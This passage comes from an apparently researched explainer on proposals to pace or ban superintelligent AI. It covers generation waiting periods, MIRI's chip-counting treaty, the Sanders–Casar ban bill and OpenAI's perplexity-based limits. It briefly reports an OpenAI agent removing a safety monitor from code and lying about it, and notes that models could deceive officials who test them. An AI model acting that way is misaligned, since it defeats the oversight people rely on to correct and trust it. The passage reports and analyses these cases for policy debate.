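| Days of work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
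| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The wait has a modest effect while people still do most of the work, and a large one once AI has made each generation very fast. A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six, however quickly the models worked. In practice, the slowdown would be smaller than the table indicates, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

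Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI objects that this is still too fast. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The table supports his claim, since a developer that now takes six months per generation could double its pace even under the 90-day rule. The agency could address this objection by using its power to extend the wait, but only if Congress told it what to look for. Otherwise a developer could expect the wait to end on schedule whether or not anyone had understood the model.

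If the wait applied only to a "much more capable" model, a company could also avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to trigger it. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a full wait would prevent this.

Anthropic's own 14-day version has a lower trigger because it applies to any model that advances the frontier. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and admits that 14 days is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that he does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days, logs which jobs use the new model or publishes the log. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by giving the records to METR, whose staff already work inside the company. At present the trial can show whether a wait disrupts Anthropic's research, but outsiders cannot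 tell whether the company keeps to it.

### Capture and abuse

Critics of Amodei have accused him of wanting rules that suit Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his June proposals would bring new accusations of trying to lock in the company's dominance. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic can afford testing, an embedded evaluator and a long wait after raising $81 billion from its share sale, while a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same expenses with a fraction of the money. Exempting smaller companies only partly solves this problem, because a challenger would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

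The opposite worry is that the rules would be too weak and make dangerous work look respectable. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, so case-by-case approval might let companies carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for the testing and pacing principles, which both require someone to judge a particular model. It is less serious for the wait, which would apply even if a model passed every test.

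Anthropic's lobbying gives both groups some support. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. As Tech Trenches describes it, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though an Anthropic employee soon said the company would revise that part. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's framework.

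Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agreed with many of the November proposals but did not believe Anthropic would fight for them. He suggested that a fair test would be for someone to write the bill the essay describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

A power to stop AI development could also be abused. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold this power (Freedom Bunker, 2026). An administration could use it to punish a company that refused a military contract, or to hold back a political ally's competitor. Vague tests such as "unacceptable risk" increase the danger because officials could more easily find a pretext.

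The October draft dealt with this danger better than the November essay. It would have required a judge to approve any halt and the government to prove its case. But proof of an imminent catastrophe may be impossible to obtain before training, or may come after a model has escaped. A more workable arrangement would let an agency impose a short halt on its own authority under published thresholds, and require it to justify any extension to a court. Amodei wants officials to act under clear procedures, so a bill based on his essay could include a similar rule.

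### The White House and foreign competitors

In September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. The new Congress that meets in January could pass a bill along Amodei's lines, but overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

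The president's objection has some force against a law that binds only American companies. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations of models. Amodei would pair the law with controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to foreign data centres, which would slow Chinese developers too, though nobody knows by how much.

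Without a federal law, American developers remain subject to state and foreign laws. According to the European Commission's guidance, the EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission could therefore order an American company to withdraw a model from the European market. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act expressly gives state officials the power to order a withdrawal from their own markets.

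## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Amodei's principles would let officials stop a dangerous model until its safety improved. Other proposals would ban superintelligence itself. Most of these would still allow someone to build it one day, but the American bill of September 2026 has no condition for lifting its ban.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

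The prohibition would stay in place until both scientists and the public were satisfied. A developer with an excellent safety case might satisfy scientists and still have to wait, because the public could refuse for other reasons, such as the fears of economic obsolescence and lost freedom mentioned in the statement's preamble.

The statement does not define how to measure either condition. Scientists could disagree about how many of them must agree to form a consensus, and it is unclear whether voters in one country could consent to a risk that everyone would share. The statement also sets no penalty and names nobody to enforce the ban. These omissions made it easier for people with very different politics to sign, but a legislature would have to supply nearly all the details of the ban.

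### A treaty based on counting chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, made a much more detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

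The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft limits the computation used in training. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

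To enforce the treaty's limits, governments would have to find the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI training) would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check what it was doing. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could do it in a month. Inspectors therefore wouldn't have to find every chip, but they would have to find nearly all the large clusters.

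Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with force against the hardware. The halt would continue until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk, and the coalition could revise the limits in the meantime. Scher and colleagues thought the proposal would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist and that better training methods could make the limits less effective.

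### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the UK and the US sought to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar announced the US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026. They introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

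The Sanders bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence in the United States. It would also require companies to stop developing advanced AI systems immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations.

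The EU uses the same computation threshold to trigger risk-management duties, but the American bill would halt development above it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twice that much computation to train, so a company could violate the pause by training a model no better than one the public has used for years.

According to Stan, the pause could end only once the department was fully staffed and had clear rules. Neither condition requires anyone to show that a particular model is safe. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, whereas a president who wanted faster progress could quickly fill the posts with people who would write lenient rules.

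Even after the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as being forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A company could not treat this penalty as a business expense, as it can with most fines.

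Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. This may be the strictest part of the bill, because it could already cover existing models. In October, OpenAI said that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

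The sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, suggests that such systems could be allowed again, since the department would supervise the removal of their dangerous capabilities. The department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence itself.

### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. The table compares both versions with the other proposals and with an earlier U.S. Senate bill, which would not ban superintelligence. That bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

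| Text | Comparison with people | Range of tasks | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (preamble) | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| MIRI draft | Superhuman | Not specified | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Matches or exceeds | Most domains | *And* works alone for long periods, and might modify itself to escape control |
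| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Matches or exceeds | A broad range | *Or* could disempower humanity |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | Exceeds | Most domains | *Or* could destroy or disempower humanity |

As LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, its criteria are joined by "and", so a system must meet all of them. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, meeting one criterion is enough, so the bill would outlaw a highly intelligent but harmless system, as well as one that was mediocre at most things but capable of overthrowing the government.

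The September change narrowed the ban considerably. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included any system that matched people over a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which would have banned roughly human-level AI. To be banned now, a system has to do better than people in most domains.

None of these texts specifies which people a system should be compared with. Suppose testers try a system on 100 kinds of intellectual work. It beats a typical adult at 90 of them, a typical professional at 60 and the world's best specialist at 20. The system is superintelligent by the first two comparisons but not by the third. The result would also change if the testers split mathematics into ten domains and counted all medical work as one.

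In September, President Trump ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This makes the word "superintelligence" harder to use, because it could now include software as simple as a spam filter.

### OpenAI's rising limit

In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The company would apply these limits even to perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The proposal is unusual for a developer because company frameworks normally treat successful safeguards as a reason to proceed.

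In that respect the proposal resembles an absolute red line, but OpenAI expects the limits to rise. They could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment grows, and as people become more capable. The first reason is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own argument that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond control because nobody understands it. In that case, more confidence in alignment wouldn't help, and people would have to get better at understanding and overseeing the system.

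OpenAI's second principle, which requires proof of adequate safeguards at each capability limit, is an ordinary safeguard threshold. The company leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which assumes that it will exceed it to some degree. Yet OpenAI also writes in the same statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Supporters of a ban could share that preference and still disagree with OpenAI about whether to build the next model.

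| Proposal | Trigger | Scope | Penalty | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | None stated | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10^24 operations, or banned research | Member countries, with pressure on others | Sanctions, then force | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
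| US bill, ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | United States, plus a duty to seek treaties | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution | None |
| US bill, pause | Training with 10^25 operations or more | United States | The same | Department staffed and rules set |
| OpenAI's limits | A capability level, not yet chosen | All frontier developers | None stated | Greater confidence in safety, or more capable people |

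Only the ban in the US bill is an absolute red line. It is "permanent" in the sense that the bill contains no way to lift it, though a later Congress could repeal it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on intelligence needs some way to measure intelligence. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the case for perplexity. To calculate it, testers give the model text that it hasn't seen in training and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

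log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. The Vanguard USA gives most of the scores in the table, which OpenAI measured on its own code. The last column converts each score into the model's average probability for the correct token (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

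| Model or event | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base, from Microsoft | 0.82 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects new transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go past until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not specify the first limit or a date for it.

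A developer can track this measure throughout pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit, without waiting for tests of the finished model. The measure also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute limit misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR researcher known online as Tenobrus, who considers it much better than compute alone for that reason.

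Pachocki himself lists four problems, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different test data, train on different mixtures and split text into tokens differently. For example, if two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first scores 0.8 per token and the second 1.0.

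This problem looks solvable. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's because both used the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring the loss per byte of text instead, which would give both models in the example the same score. Developers would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. OpenAI expects something important to happen between 0.68 and 0.70, but Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities will appear there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would come at which score. If so, any limit is partly a guess about where the danger starts.

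Third, the score misses progress made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores on OpenAI's graph. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 could therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. The graph may exaggerate the similarity, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period.

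Finally, some text is impossible to predict, so there is a lowest score that any model could reach, but nobody knows what it is. If that floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equal changes to an agreed limit might not change the danger equally.

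A developer could also try to evade the limit by deliberately worsening its model's score, for instance by leaving most code out of pretraining and teaching the model to program later. OpenAI accepts that an agreement based on perplexity would need other tests as well.

### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban cite admissions by AI companies. Sanders argues that if industry leaders say they are losing control of their models, it is irresponsible to let them build more powerful ones. MeriTalk reports that his office cited the break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Those incidents show that developers cannot reliably contain their current models. They are weaker evidence that the problem will remain unsolved, which is a necessary assumption for a permanent ban.

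His office also objected that the companies had promised to halt if their technology became unsafe but had taken no meaningful steps toward halting. That claim was too strong even on 3 September, because OpenAI had paused some of its most valuable training in August. But OpenAI itself decided how long to pause and when the safeguards were good enough, so the bill's sponsors have a fair argument for having someone else make those decisions.

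Another argument concerns consent. In a release from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders says that people throughout the world must determine the future of humanity, rather than a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs". Better engineering would not answer this argument, because a successful superintelligence could change people's lives almost as much as a failed one. The argument supports the Statement's demand for public buy-in more directly than it supports a permanent ban, which would also prevent a later public from consenting until Congress repealed it.

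Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path and wanted a ban "for the foreseeable future". The benefit of waiting and deciding later can justify such a ban much more easily than a permanent one.

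### Objections and replies

**Nobody has agreed on a test.** Critics argue that regulators can't ban superintelligent systems if they can't tell which systems qualify. Supporters can reply that many laws draw a somewhat arbitrary line. Speed limits work, even though a driver at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 69. But speed limits are easier to follow because drivers can measure their speed. US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a researcher facing 20 years in prison would have good reason to challenge a phrase like "most domains". The new department could answer much of the objection by publishing a detailed test, but it would have to choose among the comparisons in the definitions above.

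**Developers elsewhere would carry on.** Trump objects to a slowdown on the grounds that the United States is in a race with China, and that objection applies even more to a permanent ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who supports a federal AI agency, rejects the Sanders-Casar bill partly because it is unilateral. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he says that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for some years, but that a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

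Casar replies that the bill would commit the United States to seek agreements that nobody will build superintelligence. It would also use export controls to slow others down. These measures would help, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not they had succeeded. The MIRI draft deals with the objection better because it starts with both the United States and China and gives each a way to check on the other. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, has called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. He praised the bill's sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

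**The world would lose the benefits.** OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI for the sake of science, medicine and security. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause every AI system. Researchers could continue to train many specialised scientific models, which use far fewer than 10^25 operations. Nobody knows how much the world would lose from the ban alone, because that depends on how much only a superintelligence could achieve. The losses from the pause are more certain, because it would hold back general-purpose models that are much less capable than superintelligence and whose benefits are easier to predict.

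**The enforcer would become too powerful.** An agency that can refuse charters and dissolve companies could use those powers against a president's critics. Under a treaty like MIRI's, governments would also have to monitor chips and restrict what scientists may study. Supporters reply that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector. That reply is persuasive if the ban also applies to governments. According to the sponsors' release, "no person or entity" could build superintelligence. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government, so drafters who want to bind the Pentagon should name it. Otherwise, the military could be the only lawful developer.

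**Tests come after training, so people would recognise a superintelligence only after building it.** A department that had to supervise its destruction would already have failed to prevent it. By the bill's own definition, the system might be able to disempower humanity, so officials could not count on being able to destroy it. Supporters have no good reply to this objection as long as the ban applies only to the finished system, so they have moved the practical limits much earlier in development.

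### What proxies get wrong

Each detailed proposal therefore regulates something that officials can measure before a superintelligence exists. Computation is the most common choice, partly because large training runs need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide.

A compute limit stops some harmless work and misses some dangerous work. A company that trained an ordinary customer-service model from scratch could exceed 10^25 operations, while another could make a smaller model far more dangerous with better data, tools and reasoning. A developer could also start from an existing model, and the new training run might look small unless the rule counts the computation used to train the original.

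Better training methods also weaken a fixed limit over time. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, a run of 10^25 operations would produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^25 at the start. To hold capability at the same level, the limit would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24. A lower limit would apply to more universities and small companies, and inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. The MIRI draft would ban research into better methods to slow this process, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect banned research.

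Regulators can also restrict activities still further removed from the danger. Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), would impose a moratorium on building data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors could check compliance by looking for construction sites. But companies could continue to train models in existing centres, and hospitals and banks that need more capacity for ordinary computing would also have to wait.

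The precursor characteristics in the Sanders–Casar bill, such as an AI modifying its own functions, are better warnings of superintelligence than heavy use of computation. But models could deceive officials who test for these characteristics, a problem that a compute limit avoids. Drafters therefore have a reason to combine the two, so that officials use the compute limit to select models for examination and capability tests to decide what happens to them. The limit would still need regular revision, and a dangerous model trained with little computation could escape examination.

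### What the public and Congress support

Polls show broad support for restrictions, but the result depends on the question. The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside its statement in October 2025. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a stop until those conditions are met with people who want an absolute red line, so it doesn't show how many support a permanent ban.

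In January 2025, YouGov polled Britons on several policies for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. A conditional rule was much more popular than a ban: 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, while 60 percent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Campaign groups paid for both polls, and support might fall if a question also mentioned a drawback, such as slower medical research or China taking the lead in AI.

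Neither the US nor the UK had enacted a ban by the start of December 2026. The Los Angeles Times said the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won back both chambers in the November elections. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

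Trump can still veto a prohibition after the elections, because he remains president until January 2029. He told the UN that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".
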